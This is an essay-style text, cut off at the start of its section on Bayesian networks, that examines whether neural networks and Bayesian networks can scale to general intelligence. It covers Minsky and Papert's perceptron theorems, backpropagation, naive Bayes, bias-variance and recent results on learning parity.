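# Neural networks, Bayesian networks and general intelligence: is the limit computing power or understanding?

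## The argument and the two kinds of network it concerns

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed for decades about what machines still need to reach general intelligence, the ability to learn and carry out the range of intellectual tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Some expect general methods to reach it with more data and more compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system), a view known as the scaling hypothesis. Others argue that progress depends on knowing how intelligence works, and that faster computers will not provide that knowledge. This view can be called the understanding argument.

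Much of the quarrel has concerned two families of method, neural networks and Bayesian networks. Both did impressive things on small problems early on, and both drew a scaling objection, the claim that a method which works on small problems needs impractical time, data or size on large ones. From about 2012 neural networks advanced very fast, largely because their builders made them bigger, and the leading AI systems now run on them. The old argument is therefore worth taking apart piece by piece. In full it runs:

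1. Neural networks do not scale to general intelligence.
2. Bayesian networks do not scale to it either.
3. Computing power is no longer the limit, because computers are already fast enough.

Conclusion: what is missing is an understanding of intelligence.

Several well-known people have held parts of this argument. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which proved limits on what simple neural networks can do. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, came close to premises 1 and 3. He warned that networks "scale very badly" and said that the celebrated demonstrations of the 1980s could have run on the computers of 1970. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, thought purely numerical networks were inherently poor at reasoning, but he wanted to combine them with symbolic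 programs. He also granted that the early networks had needed more computation and memory than the 1960s could offer. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, held premise 3 and the conclusion. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if only people knew how to program them. The mathematician Sarah Constantin later argued that human-level AI would take a conceptual breakthrough, and that larger versions of existing deep learning systems would not be enough. Few people have held the whole argument, which appears more often in informal discussion than in published work.

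Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs one more step. Neural and Bayesian networks are not the only possible methods, and what is missing might be data, or a training trick that somebody finds by trial and error and nobody can explain. McCarthy wrote that whenever people do better than computers at a task, or computers need a great deal of computation to do as well, the designers lack understanding of the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. This principle would supply the missing step, but it concerns efficiency. McCarthy himself thought that chess programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting large amounts of computation for understanding, which leaves open whether general intelligence could be reached the same way.

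### Neural networks

A neural network is a system of simple units joined by adjustable numbers, the weights, and training on examples sets those weights. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve. The classic curve is the logistic function, an S-shape that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

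z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, each layer feeds the next, and the last layer produces the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Extra layers are useful only because of the curve. If units only multiplied and added, any stack of layers could be reduced algebraically to a single layer.

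Training starts from arbitrary weights and a measure of error E, for instance half the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. Gradient descent then changes the weights repeatedly, a little at a time, in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η sets the step size. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best weights, because each step only follows the downhill slope of the error at the current weights.

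For a weight deep inside the network the rate is awkward to find, because the weight affects the output only through all the units after it. The standard method, backpropagation, applies the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards, so that each layer's rates come from numbers already worked out for the layer after it. The smallest example has two logistic units in a row without biases, with an input of 1, weights of 0.5 and 1, and a right answer of 1. The first unit gives 0.622 and the second 0.651, which is too low. At the second unit, the output minus the right answer (−0.349) times the slope of the curve there (0.227) is −0.079. Multiplying this by the unit's input, 0.622, gives the rate for the second weight, −0.049. The rate for the first weight is the same −0.079 times the second weight (1), the first unit's slope (0.235) and the input (1), which gives −0.019. A step with η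 = 1 raises the weights to 0.519 and 1.049, and the output rises to 0.659. Training repeats this process many times on many examples.

One backward sweep computes the rate for every weight in the network and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. In a network of a million weights, nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network would take a million runs per step.

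### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Together the tables define a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability for every possible combination of values. Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, trace graph models of this general kind back to the geneticist Sewall Wright. AI researchers first used the networks in the late 1970s to model reading, in which a reader must combine expectations about meaning with the evidence of the marks on the page. Judea Pearl named them, and Charniak (1991), in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, adopted his name because it is neutral about whether the networks represent beliefs or causes. By 1991 researchers had applied them to medical diagnosis and map learning, among other things.

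The usual illustration comes from Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia entry that Pearl wrote in 1997. It has five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on; rain and sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet; wetness affects whether it is slippery. No arrow runs from season to slippery, because the season matters to slipperiness only by way of the other variables. The joint distribution is the product of the tables:

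P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

If each variable has two values, a full table of all combinations needs 31 separate numbers, while the network needs 11. With thirty variables and at most three parents each, the full table needs about a billion numbers and the network needs no more than 240.

To set up a query, we can fix the season, leave out slipperiness and use invented figures. In this example, it rains on 20% of days and the sprinkler runs on 30%, independently of the rain. The pavement is always wet if it rains and the sprinkler runs, wet with probability 0.9 if it only rains, wet with probability 0.8 if only the sprinkler runs, and dry otherwise.

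| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability of the pair | Probability of wet, given the pair | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.060 |
| yes | no | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 |
| no | yes | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.192 |
| no | no | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the pavement is wet and we want to know whether it rained. The products add up to 0.378, and the two rows with rain account for 0.186 of that, so the probability of rain rises from 20% to 0.186 / 0.378, or 49%. If we then learn that the sprinkler is on, only the rows with the sprinkler remain, and the probability of rain falls to 0.060 / 0.252, or 24%. The sprinkler explains away the wet pavement, even though rain and the sprinkler have no direct connection. We can also use the same tables in the forward direction, from cause to effect, to find that the pavement is wet with probability 0.93 given rain. Inference in a Bayesian network means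 computing the probability of some variables given others. The sum above had four rows, and with this method each further unobserved yes-or-no variable doubles the number of rows.

### One classifier, two descriptions

In the simplest case, neural networks and Bayesian networks are the same thing, although they look unrelated and their supporters have often treated them that way.

A Bayesian network can have one central variable, a category, with arrows from it to several observable features. Leaving out arrows between the features assumes that, once the category is known, one feature gives no further information about another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, illustrates this with the category "human" in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, on the site Read the Sequences. Wearing clothes is good evidence of being able to speak among things in general, but hardly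 any evidence among humans, since people without clothes can speak just as well. Statisticians call the resulting method "naive" Bayes because the assumption is usually a little false.

A filter for junk mail makes a convenient example. Say that 20% of incoming mail is spam, and that three words occur at these (again invented) rates:

| Word | Share of spam with it | Share of ordinary mail with it | Likelihood ratio if present | Likelihood ratio if absent |
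|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.808 |
| free | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.667 |
| meeting | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.089 |

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the mail is spam, divided by its probability if the mail is ordinary. A message arrives with "prize" and "free" in it and without "meeting". Before anyone reads it, the odds of spam are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Under the naive assumption each observation simply multiplies the odds by its ratio:

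0.25 × 20 × 4 × 1.089 = 21.8

Odds of 21.8 to 1 are a probability of 95.6%. Natural logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

−1.386 + 2.996 + 1.386 + 0.085 = 3.081

The probability corresponding to log odds z is e^z / (1 + e^z), which equals 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is the logistic function, the same function as in the neural unit, derived here from probability theory alone.

What remains is bookkeeping. Let each word be an input that is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. Put the logarithms of all the "absent" ratios into the bias along with the prior odds, and let each weight be the log ratio for presence minus the log ratio for absence. The weights are then 3.21 for "prize", 1.79 for "free" and −1.69 for "meeting", with a bias of −1.92. For the message above the unit computes −1.92 + 3.21 + 1.79 = 3.08, and its output is 0.956. (Give presence and absence an input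 each, and the weights are exactly the log likelihood ratios.)

Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 and concluded that the neural network algorithms people advertised as a break with logic and mathematics would turn out to have Bayesian structure wherever they worked. He also expected Bayesians to end up attaching understandable meanings to the learned weights. He was clearly right about the single unit, but the claim is much harder to make concrete for a network with many hidden layers. Such a network may still end in a logistic unit, but that unit's inputs are quantities that training has produced and no one has defined. So far, researchers can attach understandable meanings to only parts of large networks.

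The equivalence also covers only the form of the calculation, not how the weights are found. Naive Bayes gets them by counting words in each pile of mail, while gradient descent gets them by reducing the error of the final answer, and the two methods can produce different weights. Suppose a fourth word, "winner", occurs in exactly the messages that contain "prize". It adds no information, but naive Bayes multiplies by 20 a second time and gives odds of about 436 to 1. Gradient descent on the same mail would tend to split the weight of a single word between "prize" and "winner".

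### Where the two part ways

The nodes in a Bayesian network stand for things in the world, such as rain or a disease. Pearl describes the network as a model of the environment, in contrast to rule-based systems and neural networks, which he describes as models of the reasoning process. A hidden unit in a neural network stands for nothing in particular until training gives it a role, which may be hard to describe.

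The two kinds of network also get their structure from different sources. In a Bayesian network, a person who knows the subject can draw the arrows and even fill in the tables, although algorithms can also learn both from data. The designer of a neural network chooses the number of layers and the pattern of connections, usually with only a loose idea of the subject, and leaves nearly all of the content to training.

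At run time, an ordinary layered neural network carries out a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, so the amount of computation is known in advance and grows with the number of weights. The network can be used to answer the question it was trained on. A Bayesian network can be used to answer any question about its variables, in any direction, but the calculation has to account for every unobserved variable, and the amount of computation depends on the shape of the graph. Pearl notes that inference in general networks is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no method is known that is fast in every case.

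These differences explain why the argument needs two separate premises. Where the two kinds of network coincide, as in the spam filter, size is not a problem. The filter needs one weight per word, learns by counting, and classifies a message with one sum, so it can handle a vocabulary of a hundred thousand words. Its weakness is the naive assumption. Adding hidden layers removes the assumption but makes training harder. Adding arrows between the features also removes it, but the tables grow and inference takes more computation. Premise 1 concerns adding hidden layers and premise 2 concerns adding arrows, so we can conclude little about one method from a proof that the other fails.

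### What "does not scale" can mean

Critics have used the phrase for at least four different complaints, and evidence that settles one may leave the others untouched.

In *Neural Categories*, also on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky compares two designs for a network that guesses an object's unseen properties from the observed ones. If every property connects directly to every other, five properties need 10 connections and a thousand need 499,500. If each property connects only to a central category node, five need 5 and a thousand need 1,000. However, the fully connected network can represent that red objects never glow in the dark, even when they are otherwise typical of a kind that does, and the central-node network cannot easily do this. How fast a network grows therefore depends on its design and the kind of problem, so a blanket claim that "neural networks" grow too fast is hard to assess.

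The time needed for training or inference is a separate matter. Papert's example was a network that learned to tell whether two binary inputs differ. This is the two-bit case of parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Training took 2,232 repetitions, although there are only four possible inputs, and Papert asked whether one should be more impressed that the machine learned at all or that it learned so laboriously. To tell how training time grows with the number of bits, one would also need figures for longer strings, such as three, ten and fifty bits, or a theorem.

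The understanding argument also needs the work to grow exponentially, or nearly so, for premise 3 to be consistent with the other two. If the work grows much more slowly, networks that fail because they need too much computation are limited by computing power. When each extra variable doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables, so waiting for better machines is pointless. If the work grows only as the square of the number of variables, the same computer can handle about thirty-two times as many.

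A learner can run out of examples even when it has enough time. In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no variable with twenty yes-or-no parents has a table of 1,048,576 rows, one for each combination of the parents' values. Most of these combinations will never occur in the observations used to fill the table. A similar concern applies to any learner that must see a large share of the possible cases before it can handle new ones.

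The last complaint concerns how much ability each added unit of resource brings. Further gains remain possible but require far more resources. If every tenfold increase in compute removed a tenth of the remaining errors, halving the errors would take nearly four million times the compute. Observers could disagree about whether that is steady progress or a wall. The answer also depends on which abilities one measures, since a small fall in average error may or may not bring a useful new skill.

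Papert's own warning mixed several of these together. He counted both the repetitions and the machinery required, and he complained that the networks of the 1980s had succeeded on toy problems without any theoretical analysis showing that they would perform as well on problems of realistic size. He was right in 1988, but the lack of a proof that the networks would scale does not prove that they would fail to.

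Where proofs of difficulty exist, they often concern the worst case, the hardest input a problem allows, and typical inputs can be much easier. Suppose someone planning a wedding has sixty guests, three large tables and a list of pairs who must not sit together. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ ways to assign the guests to tables. Problems of this type are NP-hard, and for a big enough party, some lists could make every known method too slow to be practical. But real families have only a handful of feuds, so the planner finishes in an evening.

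McCarthy connected this to AI by observing that people often solve problems from such families far faster than the general algorithms guarantee, though they cannot solve all of them quickly. Human-like general intelligence evidently does not require mastery of the worst case, so a worst-case theorem cannot by itself show that a machine will fall short of it. But this reasoning gives defenders of networks only limited support. According to McCarthy, success on typical problems depends on properties of the problems and the methods that neither complexity theorists nor AI researchers had identified. Without knowing those properties, nobody can predict which larger problems will also be easy.

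## Minsky and Papert's case that neural networks do not scale

Before Papert's 1988 warning, he and Minsky had studied which tasks stay easy for a network as the tasks get larger. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with simple learning networks, mostly with disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the tasks got harder. Making the machines bigger or running them longer usually did not help much. The book tries to explain these failures with theorems.

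### The order of a task

A perceptron, in the book's sense, decides whether a picture has some property. The picture is a grid of squares, each black (1) or white (0). Partial functions φ₁, φ₂, … each look at some of the squares and return 1 or 0, and the machine answers yes if a weighted sum of their results is above a threshold θ:

a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … > θ

Training changes only the weights a and the threshold. The designer chooses the partial functions beforehand, often at random.

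A partial function that could examine the whole picture could compute the answer by itself, so the theory limits how many squares each one can examine. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, defined the order of a task as the smallest number k for which some machine can do it with partial functions that look at no more than k squares each. Some tasks that sound hard have a low order. A figure is convex if no two of its black squares have a white midpoint, so functions of three squares are enough, however large the picture. Recognising the outline of a circle takes functions of four squares. A low-order task can still need many partial functions, because their number can grow as the k-th power of the number of squares, but this growth is not exponential.

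XOR is the task in Papert's example, saying whether two inputs differ. A machine of order 1 can only weigh the inputs separately. It would need a weight a for x₁ and a weight b for x₂ with a > θ and b > θ (one input on, answer yes), θ ≥ 0 (both off, answer no) and a + b ≤ θ (both on, answer no). But a + b is more than 2θ, and so more than θ, which means that no such weights exist. A partial function that looks at both inputs makes the task easy:

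x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁x₂

This comes to 0 when the inputs are equal and 1 when they differ, so XOR has order 2.

Parity on n inputs has order n, which means that at least one partial function must depend on all n inputs.

1. Any function of k yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of products of at most k of them, as in the formula for XOR. We can therefore assume that all the partial functions are products.
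2. Parity depends only on how many inputs are on, and not on which ones. So we can shuffle the machine's inputs in every possible way and average the results. The averaged machine still works, and it gives the same weight to all products of the same size.
3. When m inputs are on, the number of products of size j that equal 1 is the number of ways to choose j things from m. This is a polynomial in m of degree j, so the machine's total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k.
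4. As m goes from 0 to n, the right answer changes n times, and the total has to cross the threshold each time. A polynomial of degree k can cross a horizontal line at most k times, so k must be at least n.

For XOR the total is 2m − m², a parabola that goes from 0 up to 1 and back to 0.

The weights also grow with the number of inputs. With three inputs the formula for parity is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃, and each further input doubles the largest weight. Minsky and Papert proved that no choice of weights avoids this growth. If the total has to be above 2 for odd strings and below 0 for even ones, the product of all n inputs needs a weight larger than 2ⁿ in size. For 30 inputs that is more than 1,073,741,824, and the machine also needs every one of the billion or so possible products. Training would also be slow, because building up that one weight would take about a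 billion corrections on the string of thirty ones.

A perceptron can normally serve as a summary of its data. In *Linear Separation and Learning*, a chapter of the same book, Minsky and Papert (1968) used parity as the example where the summary is bigger than the data. By their formula, storing all the weights takes about 4 gigabytes, while a plain list of every even string takes 2 gigabytes.

### Connectedness

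Parity is an artificial task, but the book's main example, deciding whether a figure is connected, is an ordinary one. A figure is connected if one can get from any black square to any other by moving through adjacent black squares.

Suppose first that each partial function depends on only a small neighbourhood. Take a long, disconnected figure that would become connected if either its left end or its right end were changed, but not if both were. Whether the figure is connected is then XOR again, with the two changes as inputs. Each change alone must push the total above the threshold. No partial function depends on both ends, so making both changes raises the total by the sum of the two increases, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

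The proof for order takes more work. Draw a grid with 2m + 1 rows of 4m² squares each, and blacken all the odd-numbered rows. The m even-numbered rows lie between them, and the figure is connected exactly when every even row has at least one black square. Shuffling the squares within each even row and averaging, as before, turns the total of an order-k machine into a polynomial of degree at most k in the row counts x₁, …, xₘ. The total must be above the threshold only when none of the counts is zero. Now let a single number t determine all the counts:

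xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))²

The first count is zero at t = 1, the second at t = 3, and so on. No count is zero when t is even, so the right answer changes 2m times as t runs from 0 to 2m. The total is a polynomial in t of degree at most 2k, so k is at least m.

The grid has roughly 8m³ squares, so the order of connectedness grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of squares. In a grid of 99 rows and 9,604 columns, which has just under a million squares, some partial function must depend on 49 squares or more. For a grid of 100 by 100 with its opposite edges joined, Minsky and Papert put the figure at many hundreds.

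A program that works one step at a time can easily compute both connectedness and parity. The book describes one that decides whether a figure is connected by moving around it while remembering only two positions. Parity is even simpler, since the program only has to store one bit and flip it whenever it reads a 1. A machine that must process the whole input at once and then add up the evidence needs far more resources for both tasks.

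### What the theorems cover, and the story about XOR

Minsky and Papert's theorems are about machines with a single layer of adjustable weights, on top of partial functions that each depend on a limited part of the input. In the popular version of the history, they noticed that a perceptron cannot compute XOR, and research on neural networks stopped. *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017) recounts that the mathematician H. D. Block admired the mathematics but objected to the title of their book, *Perceptrons*, because they had used the word for only some of the machines that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced under that name.

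A network with a hidden layer can compute XOR. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams drew a network with one hidden unit that turns on only when both inputs are on and feeds the output with a weight of −2. The network implements the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁x₂. They credited Minsky and Papert with pointing out that enough hidden units can represent any mapping from inputs to outputs.

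Hidden units also avoid the billion-fold weights. A network can compute parity on 30 inputs with 30 hidden units, where unit k turns on if at least k inputs are on. The output unit adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 if an odd number of inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Every connection has a weight of 1 or −1. The theorem about order still holds, since each hidden unit is connected to all 30 inputs, but it no longer implies that the network is impractically large.

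In 1969, researchers lacked a way to train the hidden units. A simple rule was guaranteed to find the weights of a single layer if suitable weights existed, but nobody had an equally good rule for more layers. In their last chapter, Minsky and Papert made the intuitive judgement that adding layers would prove sterile, and called for research to confirm or reject it. Their judgement was wrong, and it probably did more damage than any of their proofs.

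Minsky and Papert were not neutral either. Papert admitted to some hostility behind the work, and to annoyance at the money and effort spent on practical applications of networks. He blamed the culture of AI for turning a study of particular tasks into a verdict on all networks, when more than half of the book was about things that perceptrons can do. By then neural network research had disappointed many of its own researchers, and the rival symbolic approach had most of the funding. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword*, written for a reissue of the book, thinks we should ask what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network researchers have been missing ever since, rather than whether the book killed perceptron research.

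### The objections of 1988

Backpropagation supplied the missing method for training networks with hidden layers, and Minsky and Papert reissued their book in 1988 with an epilogue about these networks. The epilogue and Papert's essay of the same year contain the scaling objections to such networks. These objections are less precise than the book's theorems and were mostly guesses.

Papert's best-known example was a network that took 2,232 presentations to learn XOR. *XOR*, an online write-up of the original experiment, gives about 558 sweeps of four cases each, which matches that total. The number depended heavily on the settings. A faster variant of backpropagation later learned the task in an average of 5.6 sweeps, or about 22 presentations, and succeeded in all 100 trials.

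The growth in training time is more informative. Gerald Tesauro and Bob Janssens measured it in 1988 for parity on two to eight inputs and found that it rose roughly as 4ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs. If that trend continued, 30 inputs would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ times as long as two. David Rumelhart reported from his experiments that training time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Both findings can be right, because parity has the highest order a task can have, and most of the tasks people care about are probably much easier. Papert sensibly advised people to ask what networks are good for instead of whether they are good, though he expected a less favourable answer.

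#### Growing weights

In the epilogue, Minsky and Papert found the exponentially growing weights they had described in 1969 again in a trained network. Rumelhart and his colleagues had taught a network with two hidden units to tell whether a string of six bits reads the same in both directions. *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, from the same collection of write-ups, describes the weights the network learned. The two bits of each mirror pair get opposite weights, so that equal bits cancel, and the sizes of the weights for the three pairs are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. This doubling ensures that mismatches in different pairs never cancel. It also means that for a string of 60 bits, the largest weight would have to be more than 500 million times the smallest.

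The network needs such weights only because it has two hidden units. If it has two for each pair, one for each direction of mismatch, the network answers yes when all of them are off. A string of 60 bits then takes 60 hidden units and only small weights. Adding units is easier than providing exponential precision, which is one reason making networks bigger turned out to help.

#### Local minima

Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, a setting of the weights that is not the best but from which every small change increases the error. In 1968, Minsky and Papert expected this problem to defeat hill-climbing methods. Rumelhart and colleagues replied that it was irrelevant in a wide variety of tasks, but conceded that they had no definitive answer. For XOR, only about two runs in several hundred got stuck. Other experimenters soon found that success could depend heavily on the starting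 weights, so in 1988 it was reasonable to doubt that larger networks would avoid local minima as reliably.

Larger networks get stuck less often. At a point where the error is momentarily flat, it may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and the point is a trap only if the error curves upwards in every direction. If each direction were an independent coin toss, a flat point with 20 directions would be a trap about one time in a million. The directions are not independent, so this is only an intuition. But Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014, with supporting experiments, that flat points with a high error in large networks are mostly saddles, which curve downwards in at least one direction. In 2018 and 2019 Simon Du, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and their respective colleagues proved that gradient descent can fit any consistent set of training examples if the network is wide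 enough, though their proofs require networks far wider than any that people build.

#### Sampling noise

On a toy problem, the trainer can compute the gradient exactly from every possible input. XOR has four inputs and the palindrome task has 64. A 30-bit problem has more than a billion, so the trainer has to estimate the gradient from a sample. In the epilogue, Minsky and Papert raised the worry that noise in this estimate would obscure the signal.

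For most tasks it does not, because the error in an average over B random examples shrinks as 1/√B, no matter how many possible inputs there are, and over many small steps the errors largely cancel. Nearly all neural networks now learn from small random batches. But the worry is justified for tasks such as parity, where the signal is tiny.

#### Interference

Neural networks spread what they learn over many weights, so learning one thing may disturb another. Papert treated XOR as two tasks in one network, outputting yes for one-zero and outputting yes for zero-one, each of which is much easier to learn alone. A theorem supported this argument. If a picture is divided into three equal parts, A, B and C, then "more black squares in A than in C" and "more black squares in B than in C" each have order 1, but the order of the statement that both are true grows without limit as the picture grows.

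With a hidden layer, the combination needs only one hidden unit for each comparison and an output unit that requires both. Interference still occurs in another form. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums with the number one and then on sums with the number two, and it lost most of what it had first learned. The usual remedy is to mix the old and new material during training, which avoids the problem without really solving it.

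#### Extrapolation from toy problems

Papert's complaint about toy problems dated back to 1969, when he and Minsky saw no value in experiments that ignored limits which would appear as soon as the small model was made larger.

No theory of how networks behave at a realistic size ever came in the form Minsky and Papert wanted. People built the larger networks anyway, found that they worked, and later fitted scaling laws to the results. The disappointing results of the 1960s were a poor guide because the machines of that time had fixed partial functions, so enlarging them added functions that nobody had chosen for the task. A larger network with trained hidden layers can develop functions that suit the task.

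### Proofs that training is hard

Shortly after the epilogue appeared, complexity theorists gave the pessimists stronger arguments. J. Stephen Judd studied the problem of deciding whether a given network design has any setting of the weights that reproduces a given list of examples. He proved in the late 1980s that this problem is NP-hard, even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right.

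Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that training is NP-hard even for a network of only three units: two hidden threshold units that each receive all n inputs, and an output unit that combines their results. Each hidden unit divides the space of inputs in two with a flat boundary, so training means finding two boundaries that together separate the "yes" examples from the "no" examples. They showed that a fast method for this would also solve the problem of dividing items into two groups so that no forbidden combination ends up entirely in one group. That problem is NP-hard and closely related to the wedding-table problem.

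These theorems cover only the worst case, and they concern a network of a fixed size that may be only just large enough for its examples. In 2014, Roi Livni, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir tested how much the size matters by generating examples with a small network and training new networks on them. Networks of the same size had trouble fitting the examples, while larger ones fitted them easily. Blum and Rivest had already reached a similar conclusion, that the choice of network and of input encoding matters. In practice, people who train networks don't insist on the smallest one that could work. The Ingenia theorem, a much later attempt to prove that human-like behaviour cannot be learned, belongs to the same tradition.

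### More weights than examples

If larger networks are the cure for hard training, they ought to make the shortage of data worse. Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat made this case in 1992, and it was the most serious objection of the period. They split a learner's expected error on new inputs, apart from unavoidable noise, into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the learner's answer, averaged over all the training sets it might have received, is from the truth. Variance is how much the answer changes from one training set to another. A small, rigid network has high bias because it cannot represent the truth. A large, flexible one can represent it but also fits accidental features of its training examples, so its variance is high. They argued that reducing both on a hard problem takes an impractical number of examples unless the designer builds in knowledge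 of the problem. They concluded that the networks of their day were largely inadequate for difficult problems of perception, whatever the hardware, and that the real challenge was how to represent the problem.

The decomposition is a theorem and still holds, but the expectation that variance must keep rising as networks grow was wrong. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took standard image networks with far more weights than training examples and gave the 50,000 training images random labels. The networks memorised all of them. Networks of the same design, trained on the correct labels, did well on new images, so flexibility alone does not stop a network from generalising. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues then described how a model's error on new inputs changes as the model grows. The error first falls and then rises, with a peak around the point where the model can only just fit its training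 data. Beyond the peak it falls again, often to a lower level than before.

The explanation is the inductive bias of the training method, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. For example, a linear model with two weights might be trained on a single case with inputs (1, 1) and a correct output of 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly, including (1, 1) and (100, −98). Gradient descent from zero changes both weights by the same amount because their inputs are equal, so it arrives at (1, 1). For a new input of (1, 0.9), these weights give 1.9, while (100, −98) gives 11.8. Large networks have far more possible solutions, and gradient descent tends towards less extreme ones, although the theory of why it does so in deep networks is incomplete.

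Geman and his colleagues were right that learning from limited data needs a suitable bias, but they underestimated how much of that bias a general training method could supply without anyone designing it for the particular problem. Their objection also became weaker as training sets grew from thousands of examples to billions.

A preference for tame solutions helps only if similar inputs tend to have similar answers, but with parity, changing any single bit changes the answer. Minsky and Papert noticed that copying the answer of the most similar known example can do worse than chance on parity, because the closest strings all have the opposite answer.

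### Parity today

Parity is still hard to learn from examples alone. Suppose a teacher secretly picks some of 30 inputs and labels random 30-bit strings by whether the chosen inputs contain an odd number of ones. The learner has to find which of the 2³⁰ possible sets of inputs the teacher picked.

The difficulty is that partial knowledge is useless. Minsky and Papert illustrated this with two tests for telling two kinds of things apart. The first is a coin toss, and the second agrees with the first for things of one kind and disagrees for things of the other. Neither test alone gives any information, but together they identify the kind. The formula used in the spam filter, which Minsky and Papert derive in the same chapter, does not help here. When the answer depends on a secret set of inputs, a guess at the set that misses one input or includes one too many gives the right answer exactly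 half the time, the same as a guess that is wrong about all of them.

Gradient descent needs such partial progress. The gradient depends on how the right answers correlate with the way small adjustments to the weights change the output. For random strings, the squared correlations of any one function with all 2³⁰ possible parities add up to a fixed total, so on average each parity gets about a billionth of it. The correlation is therefore around 1 in 33,000, which noise hides unless each estimate of the gradient averages about a billion examples. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved a result of this kind in 2017. It covers any network trained by gradient descent with limited precision, so a larger network does not help. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon found an exception, in which a specially constructed network trained on exact single examples imitates some other learning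 algorithm, but nobody trains networks like that.

The data are sufficient to find the secret inputs. Each labelled string is a linear equation in 30 unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so school algebra usually finds them from little more than 30 examples. The understanding argument is therefore right in this case, since a learner that knows the structure of the problem finishes at once, while one that does not could need more computing power than any computer has. It is less clear how much this matters for general intelligence, because people would not find the secret inputs by looking at examples either. They would need to know the algebra, and a language model that knows the algebra can write the same short program.

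Parity is easier to learn when the secret set is small. Boaz Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary networks learn parities of k out of n inputs in a number of steps that grows roughly as nᵏ, which is close to the best such methods can do. There are 19,600 possible sets of 3 inputs out of 50, compared with more than 10¹⁴ sets of 25. During training, the error hardly changes for a long time and then drops suddenly, although the weights have been moving toward a solution all along.

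If all the inputs count, as in the original task, whether gradient descent learns parity efficiently depends on the starting weights. Emmanuel Abbe, Elisabetta Cornacchia and colleagues proved in 2025 that it does if each starting weight is randomly +1 or −1. Adding enough bell-curve noise to those weights makes gradient descent fail.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have difficulty with parity. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that a transformer can represent parity for long strings only with weights that a slight change would spoil. Training rarely finds such weights.

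Parity becomes much easier to learn when a network writes out intermediate steps. To find the parity of eight secret bits, it can first write down the parity of each of four pairs, then combine the results two at a time, and then combine the last two. Each step is an XOR of two bits that are already written down. With 30 inputs, there are only 435 pairs to consider for the first step, instead of about a billion subsets. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, can learn parity efficiently when their training data includes such steps. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki extended this to a simple transformer in 2025. A single update is enough if the correct intermediate results are supplied during training, while any gradient method of limited precision needs an impractical number of updates without them.

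This fits *Perceptrons* well. A transformer that answers immediately must compute the answer in a fixed number of parallel stages, while one that writes out its work can go step by step, as the programs for parity and connectedness do. Minsky and Papert also argued that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure", and worked examples provide such structure. Somebody has to supply them, but a few may be enough. In 2025, Nikolaos Tsilivis and colleagues studied transformers whose training data for parity consisted mostly of bare answers, with a few fully worked examples. Learning to imitate this data did not teach the transformers the task unless the resources were extreme. When the researchers then rewarded correct final answers, the transformers increasingly produced the long, worked solutions and learned the task.

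## Why inference and learning in Bayesian networks become intractable

Minsky and Papert's theorems are about what simple neural networks can compute, while the best-known objection to Bayesian networks is about inference, or getting answers from a network once it has been built.

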